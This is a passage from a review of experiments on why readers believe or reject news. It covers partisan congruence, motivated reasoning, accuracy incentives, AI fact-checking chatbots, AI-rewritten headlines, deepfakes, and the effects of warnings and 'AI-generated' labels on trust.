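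Manghi writes that opinion and error were linked in all three rounds, but his estimates for the separate rounds only weakly support this. The link was close to zero for undisclosed GPT-4 fakes, though not significantly weaker than for human-written fakes. The experiment therefore does not establish that opinion affects judgements of AI-generated fakes less, and it gives no sign that opinion affects them more.

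The link between prior opinion and verdict was significantly stronger in the round with the AI score than in the opening round. Manghi suggests that the score made people more suspicious in general and that they directed this suspicion mainly at news they disliked. But the score always came in the last round, so tiredness or practice could also have played a part. Each round also had its own pool of 16 items, with a different mix of topics. LGBT rights and gender identity made up 36% of the items in the last round, 18% in the opening round and 7% in the middle one. Participants' opinions varied most on this topic. If opinion also sways judgement more on this topic, the link would have been stronger in the last round even without the AI score. Manghi allowed for some topics being harder than others, but not for opinion mattering more on some topics.

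Participants made 26 points more errors when Grok's score was between 35% and 65% than when it fell outside that range. The gap was 16 points after Manghi allowed for differences between items. This is consistent with people ignoring vague scores, but the stories Grok could not classify clearly may also have been hard for people to judge. Manghi did not assign the scores at random, so he cannot separate the two explanations.

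### Truth against congruence

Few researchers doubt that people find false claims more believable when the claims match their politics. Walke and Nürnberger (2026), in *Belief in False Information*, found eight studies of this question, and all eight showed the effect, though that count doesn't measure its size. The source's politics also matter. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, conservatives rate misinformation from conservative sources as more accurate than liberals do, and the reverse holds for liberal sources.

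Sultan, Tump and colleagues, who also tested time pressure, carried out the largest analysis. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (2024) pooled the raw data of 31 American experiments, with 11,561 people and 256,337 judgements. People were right 68% of the time, with an average d′ of 1.19. They were clearly more willing to believe headlines that suited them, with a threshold for belief lower by an estimated 0.29 on the same scale as d′. Congruence made no clear difference to discernment, so people were probably no better or worse at telling which of these headlines were true. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* reports the same pattern for statements by politicians, with congruence having an effect of about 0.66 on overall belief and only about 0.08 on discernment.

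Hubeny and colleagues found that opinion affected judgements more than truth did. They showed 80 political headlines to 274 Democrats and Republicans. True headlines seemed truer than false ones by an average d′ of only 0.52, while the threshold for believing a headline was 0.66 lower when it was congruent with the participant's politics. Because that gap is larger than d′, a typical participant would, by these averages, believe more of the congruent false headlines (about 38%) than of the incongruent true ones (about 33%).

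Two experiments that paid some people for accuracy also had unpaid groups, whose answers allow the same comparison: Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2023), *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, and Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*. The table shows how many percentage points more often people believed true items than false ones, and congruent items than incongruent ones.

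| | True over false | Congruent over incongruent |
|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues, news headlines | 30 | 24 |
| Hubeny and colleagues, news headlines | 18 | about 23 |
| Stein and colleagues, claims nobody had seen before | 15 | 27 |

These figures depend heavily on the choice of items. Rathje and colleagues picked headlines that Democrats and Republicans had judged very differently in a pretest, which makes opinion look more important than it would be for ordinary news. In the experiment by Pennycook, Epstein and Mosleh, whether a headline was true affected people's accuracy ratings much more than politics did.

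Stein and colleagues' claims are the closest of the three sets to what a forger can produce with a language model. The researchers wrote tweet-length summaries of 20 politically charged findings from academic journals, then changed half of the summaries to contradict the research. No participant could have seen a fact check of these claims, and few would have known whether they were true. With so little else to go on, participants believed 52% of the false claims that suited their politics and only 40% of the true claims that didn't.

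Loth and colleagues found that the political orientation of visitors to the JudgeGPT website was only weakly related to their judgements, which is compatible with a large effect of prior opinion. Congruence depends on the story as well as the reader's orientation. Suppose left-wing readers believe 70% of stories that suit the left and 40% of those that suit the right, and right-wing readers do the opposite. If they see equal numbers of each kind, both groups believe 55% of the stories overall. The correlation between orientation and belief is then zero, even though both groups believe congruent stories more often by 30 percentage points. To detect this effect on JudgeGPT, Loth and colleagues would have to code which side each item favours.

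Political orientation can have an effect of its own. In Sultan and colleagues' pooled data, Republicans were worse than Democrats at telling true news from false. One explanation they mention is that the false news in circulation tends to favour conservative positions and the true news liberal ones, so Republicans who favour their own side make more mistakes than Democrats who do the same.

### Four possible causes

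Suppose a reader who wants less immigration sees a false headline saying that burglaries doubled after a hostel for asylum seekers opened, and she says it is true. She may want it to be true, and that may make the story seem more credible than it is (motivated reasoning). Or she may find it plausible because she has long believed that immigration raises crime. She may also have accepted the story without checking it, though she would have looked for faults in one that said the opposite. Or she may not believe it, and call it true to support her side.

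The second possibility needs no bias. Suppose she thinks it 70% likely that burglaries rise when a hostel opens, and that half the headlines she sees are invented. Suppose also that forgers write equal numbers of stories saying that burglaries rose and that they fell. A true report would then say "rose" 70% of the time and an invented one 50% of the time, so the chance that a "rose" headline is true is

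0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) = 58%.

For a reader who thinks a rise only 30% likely, the figure is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 38%. The two readers differ by 20 points over the same headline, though both have reasoned correctly from their prior beliefs. An experimenter who recorded only their answers could easily mistake this difference for motivated reasoning.

Familiarity could produce the same gap. People hear more news that fits their opinions, and Sultan and colleagues found that people were much more likely to believe familiar headlines, though only six of their 31 studies measured this. They warn that familiarity may explain some or all of the congruence effect. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Stein and colleagues found a large effect for claims that were new to everyone, although people could have met similar claims before.

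The evidence that unequal scrutiny matters much for headlines is mixed. If readers mainly used their time to find faults in news they disliked, time pressure should have changed the partisan gap, but in Sultan and colleagues' experiment it did not. However, the larger pooled analysis found that congruence shifted the threshold more for people who scored high on the cognitive reflection test. Kahan would predict this pattern, while Pennycook and Rand argued against it in *Lazy, not biased*. The effect was small (0.16), and several large studies did not find it. High scorers were also much better overall at telling true news from false, so the finding gives little reason to discourage careful thinking.

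Hubeny and colleagues used personality traits to test two explanations for the partisan gap. If readers protect their opinions because it feels bad to have them threatened, the gap should be larger in people who are anxious, have low self-esteem or identify strongly with others who share their views. None of these traits was related to it. If the cause is strong prior belief, the gap should be larger in overconfident people and smaller in open-minded ones. But narcissism, which goes with overconfidence, made no difference, and people who scored high on openness had a slightly larger gap. Neither explanation was well supported, although people who admitted that their beliefs might be wrong did show a smaller gap once the researchers controlled for party. Experiments that change people's motives are more informative.

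### Paying for the right answer

Paying readers for correct answers should end insincere ones, because anyone who calls a false story true to support their side loses the payment. It may also weaken motivated reasoning by giving readers a stronger reason to be accurate. It should not change answers based on an honest prior belief, since someone who sincerely thinks a story is true will say so with or without payment.

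Rathje and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged 16 headlines, and offered some participants up to a dollar for correct answers. In the first experiment, payment raised the average score from 10.4 to 11.0 out of 16 and cut the gap between belief in congruent and incongruent news by 31%.

Almost all of the improvement came from true news that favoured the other party. Participants believed 38% of these headlines without payment and 52% with it. Across the four experiments combined, payment had no significant effect on belief in false headlines, whichever party they favoured.

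Participants who were paid for correct answers might have guessed what fact-checkers would say instead of giving their own opinion. Rathje and colleagues tested this in their last experiment by giving some participants a short text about how much people value accuracy and a promise of feedback on their answers, but no money. Belief in the other party's true news rose from 35% to 44% in this group, compared with 49% among those who were paid. The unpaid participants had no financial reason to say something they did not believe, so at least part of the change was probably real.

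Rathje and colleagues tested the opposite motive by paying some people to pick out the headlines that members of their own party would like. Those people became less accurate, and their partisan bias didn't fall unless they were also paid for accuracy. They were also more willing to share news that suited their side, whether it was true or false. Likes on social media offer a similar reward.

Payment raised conservatives' scores more than liberals'. Conservatives scored 9.3 without payment and 10.1 with it, while unpaid liberals scored 10.9. Rathje and colleagues say payment closed about half the gap, but they are comparing paid conservatives with unpaid liberals. Payment also raised liberals' scores, so when both groups were paid, the gap narrowed by less than half.

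The sums were small, and the average participant got no bonus because earning one required at least 13 correct answers. Stein and colleagues offered stronger incentives. Half of the 350 people in their first study received only a flat fee, while the rest also gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each mistake.

| Claims believed | Unpaid | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| True, suits the reader's politics | 68% | 66% |
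| True, goes against them | 40% | 47% |
| False, suits them | 52% | 42% |
| False, goes against them | 26% | 25% |

In Stein and colleagues' first study, payment did reduce belief in congruent falsehoods, by ten points. The penalty for mistakes may explain the difference from Rathje and colleagues' result, or people may hold less firmly to a claim they have only just encountered. Two-thirds of the partisan gap remained despite the payment. In a second study, which recruited 402 people from a different website and raised the stakes to $1.50 per answer, 78% of the gap remained.

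They then tested whether people relied on their politics only when a claim seemed equally likely to be true or false. In a third study, participants neither gained nor lost money by calling a claim false, so that was the safe answer for anyone who was unsure. One group gained only 50 cents for accepting a true claim but lost $1.50 for accepting a false one, so accepting a claim made financial sense only if it was at least 75% likely to be true. More than half of the partisan gap still remained. Many participants were evidently quite confident in beliefs that matched their politics, though they had never seen the claims before.

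Insincerity can therefore explain at most about a third of the gap in most of these experiments, and probably less, because payment may also have made people think harder. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' paid groups spent slightly longer on each headline. Manghi paid participants for every round and opinion still predicted errors, which also suggests that insincerity is not the main explanation. But payment cannot settle the main dispute, which is whether people's wishes bias their judgement without their noticing or they reason correctly from honest prior beliefs, because they would sincerely believe the result in either case.

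### News that carries no information

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, found a way to separate what people wish were true from what they already believe. He asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on topics such as crime, refugees and racial discrimination. For each question, they gave a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the true answer was higher or lower than their figure. The message came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong, and they judged how likely it was to be from True News.

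Participants cannot tell from the message whether it came from True News or Fake News. A participant who has just said that "higher" and "lower" are equally likely should expect both sources to say "higher" half the time. In the calculation for the burglary headline, this amounts to replacing both readers' beliefs with 50%, which gives everyone the same result, 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 50%. Participants' prior beliefs about the subject, however strong, are already included in their own figures and give them no further reason to trust one message over the other.

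People nevertheless thought that messages favouring their party were 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages favouring the other side. The difference was significant for eight of the nine political topics and larger among stronger partisans. Trust in messages on neutral topics was between these two levels. A repeat of the experiment a year later with new participants gave the same main results.

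Some participants might have misunderstood the task or given a figure that was not really their midpoint. Thaler checked for both and found that neither was likely to explain the result. This is the best evidence that motivated reasoning affects how people judge news, because honest prior beliefs, insincere cheering for a well-known story and familiarity with a headline have so little room to operate. (Someone could still have answered insincerely out of loyalty to a party, but would have had to do so about an abstract message with no story attached.)

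Participants also trusted fake messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true ones that corrected them. If someone's guess about crime is too high because she is inclined to think that crime is bad, the true message is that the figure is lower, and she is less willing to trust it. The messages also changed participants' answers to the original questions, which tended to move further from the average opinion even though participants had learned nothing.

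Thaler's experiment shows that motivated reasoning exists, but not how much of the partisan gap in judgements of ordinary news it explains. The nine-point gap he found is roughly a third of the 23 to 27 points in the headline experiments. This comparison is only suggestive, because his participants stated probabilities, while those in the headline experiments mostly gave yes-or-no answers. Real stories also contain details that people can interpret to suit themselves, as in Fryer, Harms and Jackson's model, whereas Thaler's messages did not. Motivated reasoning probably explains part of the gap, and prior beliefs much of the rest.

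The remedy likely to work depends on why prior opinion changes readers' verdicts. Readers who are insincere or careless need a reason to be accurate, while readers who sincerely find a false story plausible need better information from a source they will accept.

### Fact-checkers that take sides

A chatbot could supply that information, and a company could give the chatbot the reader's politics to make it more acceptable. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, tested whether sharing the reader's politics makes a difference. They built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and expressed left-leaning views, and the other did the same on the right, using outlets such as Fox News. Both also had to cite fact-checking sites where possible.

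In the first study, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5. They then discussed four headlines with each chatbot and rated them again. In a second study, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight.

| Average change in trust | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot right | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, chatbot right | −0.78 | −0.85 |
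| True headline, chatbot wrong | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, chatbot wrong | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The chatbots changed readers' minds whether or not they shared the readers' politics. For false headlines, it made no detectable difference how far readers thought the chatbot's politics were from their own. For true headlines, it mattered only when the headline went against the reader's politics. Readers then gained slightly less trust in the headline if the chatbot also seemed to oppose their politics.

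It is less clear whether correction had less effect when a headline matched the reader's politics. He et al. write that trust in false headlines fell less in such cases, but the coefficient they report has the opposite sign, so that result is difficult to use.

These effects are much more encouraging than Manghi's, whose participants gained nothing from an AI score. A percentage alone gives readers no reason to change their minds, while these chatbots gave a verdict, explained it and cited sources. Participants also had to talk to the chatbot before rating a headline again, and some may have changed their ratings because they thought they were expected to. The study by He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, and no group that used a politically neutral one.

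A mistaken verdict lowered trust in a true headline about as much as a correct verdict raised it. Mistakes were fairly rare here because the chatbots could consult human fact-checkers. The chatbots labelled 80–91% of headlines correctly, with the right-leaning one slightly less accurate. They would not have that help with a new story that nobody has checked, and readers might follow their verdicts just as readily.

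When given the choice, people mostly picked a chatbot that matched their politics: 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one, and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. This is selective exposure in the choice of fact-checker, and it does little harm as long as both chatbots give the same correct verdicts. It would matter a great deal if one company's chatbot were less accurate about stories that suited its users.

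### Rewording the other side's news

Paying people mainly helped them accept true news from their opponents. Rewording that news might do the same more cheaply. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) chose ten opinion headlines that conservatives distrusted from the liberal broadcaster MSNBC and had OpenAI's o3-mini tone them down.

In the first study, the model could only replace emotional words with milder ones, such as changing an "attack" on the Civil Rights Act to a "criticism". Among 176 Republicans who read a mixture of original and altered headlines, trust was 0.05 points higher for the altered ones on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The changes also had no significant effect on how complete the headlines seemed or how open people were to the argument. Other conservatives who saw both versions side by side found the milder ones slightly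 less biased, but ordinary readers see only one version.

In the second study, the model could rephrase whole sentences in a style closer to conservatives' writing. The original headline about the Civil Rights Act called Donald Trump's move "a license to discriminate". The new one said that people viewed the move as permitting discrimination. This time conservatives found the headlines more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to engage with them. Liberals did not react against the changes.

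Some of that gain may have come from a weaker claim rather than a better style. It is easier to accept that some people view an order as discriminatory than that it is, and a reader can do so without changing her mind about the order. Feroz and Kunst also used opinion pieces, so their results concern trust in the other side's arguments, not the ability to tell true news from false.

The researchers also asked six AI models to predict the results by answering the questions in the role of each participant. All six predicted that the milder words in the first study would work, so a newsroom that relied on such simulations would have adopted a change that had no effect on its readers. Three also wrongly predicted that liberals would dislike the rephrased headlines in the second study.

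Writers of fake news can also use the successful method, because it does not depend on the story being true. A model that can make a liberal headline more acceptable to conservatives could presumably do the same for an invented one, though Feroz and Kunst did not test this. Prior belief would still limit the effect of a change in style, because a reader who finds the claim itself implausible has a reason to reject it in any wording.

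## Whether doubt spreads to true news

Readers can also wrongly reject true news. When Rathje and colleagues paid people for correct answers, accuracy improved mainly because people accepted more true headlines that favoured the other party. Generative AI could lead readers to reject true news more often, because anyone who knows how easily a machine can fake a story has a reason to doubt every story.

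### How sceptical readers already are

Pfänder and Altay pooled 303 comparisons between ratings of true and false news. People rated true news higher than false news by 1.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.22), and true news was rated higher in 298 of the comparisons. People were also somewhat better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations (0.24 to 0.39). This difference, which Pfänder and Altay call a scepticism bias, appeared in 203 of the comparisons.

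Pfänder and Altay measure bias as the error on true items minus the error on false ones. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), the bias is positive when the average ratings of true and false items add up to less than 1. A cautious reader who rates true stories 0.55 and false ones 0.25 has a bias of 0.20, even though both ratings are on the correct side of 0.5. They found that the bias comes partly from such low confidence and partly from real misjudgements.

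The bias also depends on how researchers run the test. It was 0.23 for bare headlines and 0.56 for headlines with a picture and an opening sentence, perhaps because these look like social media posts and people trust news less there. Three papers, with 10,170 American participants, found the opposite bias, towards believing too much. These papers used headlines collected from news outlets as they appeared, whereas most others took their false headlines from fact-checking sites. Discernment was also below average in these papers. Readers may therefore be less sceptical of fresh news, and worse at judging it, than the overall figures suggest.

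Much of what looks like general doubt is doubt about news that conflicts with readers' own views. The bias towards scepticism was 0.58 for this incongruent news and −0.20 for congruent news, which was not significantly different from zero.

These results do not show that AI has made readers more sceptical. Only two of the 67 articles used false items written by AI, and an average over many studies can't show a change over time.

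### Uncertainty after a deepfake

A deepfake is a video or audio recording in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't. In 2018 BuzzFeed published one in which Barack Obama seemed to call Donald Trump a crude name, before a split screen showed the comedian Jordan Peele speaking the words. Two researchers at Loughborough University used it in an early experiment on deepfakes, published in 2020. They showed 2,005 British people either the whole video or one of two clips without the reveal, then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump this name.

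| Version shown | "Yes" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 4-second clip | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second clip | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

Leaving out the reveal made more people unsure, but it did not make more people believe Obama had said the insult. The insult was out of character for him, which probably protected viewers. A more plausible fake remark might have deceived more of them. Some of the uncertainty was reasonable, since viewers could hardly know what Obama had said in private.

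The researchers then measured trust in news on social media on a four-point scale. People who answered "I don't know" trusted such news 0.175 points less than the others, after adjusting for their trust before the video. But the clips left only about 8.5 more people in every 100 unsure, so the fall in average trust through uncertainty was 0.085 × 0.175, or about 0.015 points, which is statistically significant but tiny.

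Even this small figure is uncertain. The researchers could randomly assign the videos but not people's uncertainty, so some other difference between those who were unsure and the rest might explain the lower trust. Everyone also saw at least part of a deepfake, so the experiment can't compare their trust with that of people who saw none. The researchers worry that seeing many such videos would make people generally cynical, but a single viewing can't test this.

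### Warnings about AI

News reports often warn that AI can fake convincing stories. Tulin and colleagues tested the effect of such a warning on 897 Canadians in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video showing how ChatGPT and Midjourney could produce an illustrated false report that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. A second group watched a video of the same tools producing a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes, and a third group saw no video. Neither video gave tips on how to spot a fake. Everyone then judged four true and four false news items.

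The odds that people called an item fake were 1.16 times as high after the disinformation video as without a video. For someone who would otherwise call half the items fake, that means a rise to about 54%. The effect was about the same for true and false news. The art video had a smaller, non-significant effect, but the difference between the two videos was not significant either. Most people who saw the disinformation video wrote that they felt scared and no longer knew what to believe.

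The disinformation video did not improve discernment. The average d′ was 0.12 without a video and 0.14 after the disinformation video, both close to chance. The video gave people a reason to be suspicious but did not help them tell which news was fake.

The evidence that suspicion rose is weaker than the figure of 1.16 suggests. The statistical test behind it treats each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which makes a chance difference more likely to look significant. Tulin and colleagues also calculated one response-bias score per person, and on this measure the three groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.12). The scores still leaned more towards "fake" after the disinformation video (0.22) than without one (0.07).

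A warning can also lower trust in AI without protecting people from a misleading article. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, ran two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Most participants read a one-sided article, written mainly by ChatGPT, that argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone in the end. In the second experiment, the article included invented evidence, such as a professor's finding that tax incentives had raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. This version moved people towards the theory whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author.

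Before the article, some participants read an explanation of how AI systems repeat human biases and make up facts. The explanation lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence in either experiment. ChatGPT's own disclaimer, that it can make mistakes, had no effect either. A short correction after the article did reduce its influence, by 0.36 standard deviations. The explanation alone reduced it by 0.25 in the same experiment, so the two effects may not differ much. Participants who got both held views that were not significantly different from those of people who had never read the misleading article.

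Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who had read the warning knew the source was unreliable but did not know enough economics to find the flaws in its arguments. The correction identified some of those flaws. The experiments did not include an accurate article by AI, so they can't show whether the warning would also have made people reject one. They also measured agreement with an economic theory, on which people can reasonably differ, rather than belief in particular false claims.

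### Labels on AI-generated news

A label applies to a single item, so it could in principle direct doubt more precisely than a general warning. But an "AI-generated" label indicates how a story was produced, not whether it is true.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed 1,976 Americans 16 headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT had rewritten half of the true headlines and half of the false ones. Some participants rated how accurate the headlines were, and others rated how willing they would be to share them. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" lowered these ratings by an average of 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for labelling it false. The "AI-generated" label had a similar effect on true and false headlines, so it made people more sceptical without helping them tell the two apart. It lowered ratings just as much when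 the researchers wrongly applied it to human-written headlines.

Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals on a six-point scale. Labelling ChatGPT's versions lowered their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points, removing almost all of this difference.

A second experiment, with 3,003 people in the United States and Britain, examined why the label has this effect. The label made no significant difference when participants read that AI had only polished a journalist's text or written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When they read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered their ratings about as much as it did with no explanation. People apparently assume "AI-generated" means no journalist was involved. A newsroom that applies the label after using AI only for light editing would therefore lose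 credibility unless it explained the label.

Altay and Gilardi found that labels made readers doubt the labelled headlines but did not significantly change their ratings of unlabelled headlines or their trust in news or journalists. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a similarly limited effect for texts about a policy. Labels made the texts seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but did not significantly change support for it or concern about misinformation online.

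Even so, some doubt does spread to true news. In earlier experiments with 4,034 Americans, Longoni, Pennycook and colleagues (2022) found that people were more likely to reject true headlines when they thought AI had written them. Manghi's AI truth scores may have had a similar effect, since participants rejected more true items when they saw the scores, although the increase was only marginally significant.

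Labels on images seem to affect unlabelled content too. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people to judge true and false claims, some with AI-generated images and some with human-made ones. As intended, labelling the AI images made people less likely to believe the false claims shown with them. But it also made people less likely to believe true claims with labelled images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images.

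This last effect may appear with pictures but not headlines because a picture serves as evidence. If some pictures carry an AI label, an unlabelled one looks genuine, and readers may take it as support for the claim beside it. Someone spreading fake news can exploit this by attaching a false claim to a real photograph.

Labelling only some AI-generated pictures can also make readers more likely to trust the fakes that go unlabelled. Suppose 30 of every 100 news pictures are AI-generated and platforms label 20 of them. Of the 80 pictures without a label, only 10 are AI-generated, or 12.5% instead of 30%, so a reader has good reason to trust unlabelled pictures more than she would if there were no labels. But many platforms rely on users to declare AI content, and a screenshot can remove the hidden data that would identify it. The 10 unlabelled AI-generated pictures are therefore likely to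 include most of those made to deceive, and she will trust these more too.

Honest publishers also have a reason to dislike labels. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews research in which readers checked sources more often when a newsroom disclosed in detail how it had used AI and who had supervised it. Readers preferred this much detail, but they also reported less trust and were less inclined to subscribe. According to a review of studies in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), labelled content can also get less engagement, which could discourage people from disclosing that they used AI.

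### What doubtful readers do next

Readers who lose faith in the news could switch to another source, read less news or rely more on the outlet they trust most. Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues tested whether people would switch to AI in *It's All Fake News!* (2025). They gave 637 Americans a short invented story about a health crisis in a town called Greenfield. Depending on the version, either traditional or social media had reported the crisis accurately, made honest mistakes or lied. A control group read about the town's harvest festival. Participants then said how often they planned to get news from different sources in the coming week, from 1 (never) to 7 (six or seven days).

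The table shows the average answers of the control group and of those who read about traditional media.

| Story | Plans to use traditional news | Plans to use AI for news |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest festival | 3.18 | 3.11 |
| Media lied on purpose | 3.14 | 2.75 |
| Media made mistakes | 3.05 | 2.65 |
| Media reported accurately | 3.50 | 2.57 |

With earlier habits accounted for, people who read about lies or mistakes planned to use traditional news less than those who read about accurate reporting, but not significantly less than the control group. So praise for the media may have raised people's intentions more than criticism lowered them. The evidence of harm was slightly stronger for social media, where a story about honest mistakes made people plan to use it less than both other groups did. Neither political ideology nor prior trust in the media clearly changed any of these results.

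Rasul and colleagues expected people to turn to AI when they read that traditional media had misinformed the public. Instead, these people planned to use AI for news less than the control group did. Rasul and colleagues suggest that cynicism about one source had spread to others. The last row of the table makes this doubtful, because people who read that the media had been accurate planned to use AI even less. Perhaps reading about news coverage of a health crisis makes people less willing to use AI, whether or not the coverage was accurate.

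In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) used records of what readers did after their trust fell. They worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper that employs one of the researchers. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, 94% of them subscribers, took one of two short picture quizzes. People got only 28% of the answers right when asked which pictures AI had generated, compared with 88% when asked in which countries photographs had been taken.

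The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations and lowered trust in news outlets and social media platforms by about 0.05, including trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. (The fall in trust was 0.1 in the earlier working paper.) Yet among the roughly 6,000 people whose visits the researchers could track, those who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more than the others over the next three days. The difference then shrank and was no longer significant after five days. Five months later, the share who still subscribed was 1.1 percentage points higher among those who had taken the AI quiz. Few people in either group cancelled, so this meant about a third fewer cancellations.

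Campante and colleagues explain how readers can trust a newspaper less and still want it more. In their model, readers value an outlet less when its reports vary more around the truth. Suppose this variance is 1 for a good newspaper and 3 for a poor rival. AI-generated fakes then add 2 to the rival's variance but only 0.5 to the newspaper's, because its journalists catch most of them. The newspaper's variance rises to 1.5, so readers are right to trust it less. But the rival's rises to 5, so the newspaper's lead grows from 2 to 3.5.

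Even without the AI quiz, participants gave the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* an average trust rating of 2.9 out of 3. The extra visits came from its heavy readers, while light readers did not visit more. The experiment therefore shows that doubt can strengthen an existing loyalty, but not that it helps people find a reliable outlet. A reader whose favourite site is unreliable might respond to a warning about AI by relying on that site even more. The change in attitudes may also have been brief, because a survey of a different sample in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust.

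The results of Rasul and colleagues and of Campante and colleagues are compatible. Participants in Greenfield's story learned that the media themselves had spread falsehoods, whereas the AI quiz showed people that they could not identify fakes on their own, which made a professional newsroom look like a solution. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* describes a larger experiment with about 150,000 subscribers of a large German outlet. It tests whether an article on how to spot deepfake videos also brings readers back.

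### When scepticism is worth its cost

Pfänder and Altay argue that because people see far more true news than false, rejecting true news may harm the accuracy of their beliefs more than accepting false news. In the earlier example, reader A accepts 80% of true items and 40% of false ones, while the more sceptical reader B accepts 60% and 20%. The table illustrates this by showing how reader A's judgements of 1,000 items would change if a warning made her respond like reader B.

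| False share of the news | Additional true items rejected | Additional false items rejected | True items lost per false item avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 | 2 | 99 |
| 5% | 190 | 10 | 19 |
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 4 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The last column is also the break-even point. If 5% of the news is false, the change is worthwhile only if believing a false item does at least 19 times as much harm as rejecting a true one. In general,

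break-even ratio = [(1 − p) / p] × (fall in H / fall in FA)

where p is again the false share of the news, and H and FA are the shares of true and false items that she accepts. In a typical headline experiment p is one half, so a warning that makes people reject more of everything looks harmless there, though it would be costly where most news is true. A warning that also improved discernment would lower FA more than H and be worthwhile at a lower ratio.

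The harm from a mistake varies widely between stories. Someone who believes a false report that her heart medicine is poisonous may stop taking it, which could easily be 19 times as bad as ignoring a true report about a new drug. But rejecting a true flood warning could kill her. For most political news, neither mistake has such immediate consequences, and there is no obvious reason to think believing a false story is 19 times as bad as rejecting a true one.

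Readers lose far fewer true items if they direct their doubt at the right sources. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 items come from familiar outlets and only nine of these are false, while the other 100 come from unknown sites and 41 are false. Overall, 5% are still false. If the reader becomes more sceptical only of the unknown sites, she avoids about eight false items and loses about 12 true ones. If she were equally sceptical of the familiar outlets, she would avoid only two more false items but lose 178 more true ones.

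This only works if readers can recognise unreliable sources, which is harder when a propaganda site looks like a local newspaper or a new owner fills a familiar site with AI-generated content. Tulin and colleagues add that the right amount of scepticism depends on the situation, and that more may be appropriate in a crisis, when false reports are more common.

A reader does not have to accept or reject a story straight away. Tulin and colleagues cite research that links checking behaviour, such as reading fact checks, with scepticism that comes from wanting to be accurate. If checking takes five minutes, it is worth doing for the few stories that would change what she does. If a story is only hours old, she may do better to wait, since Aslett and colleagues found that searching online about such stories made people more likely to believe false ones.
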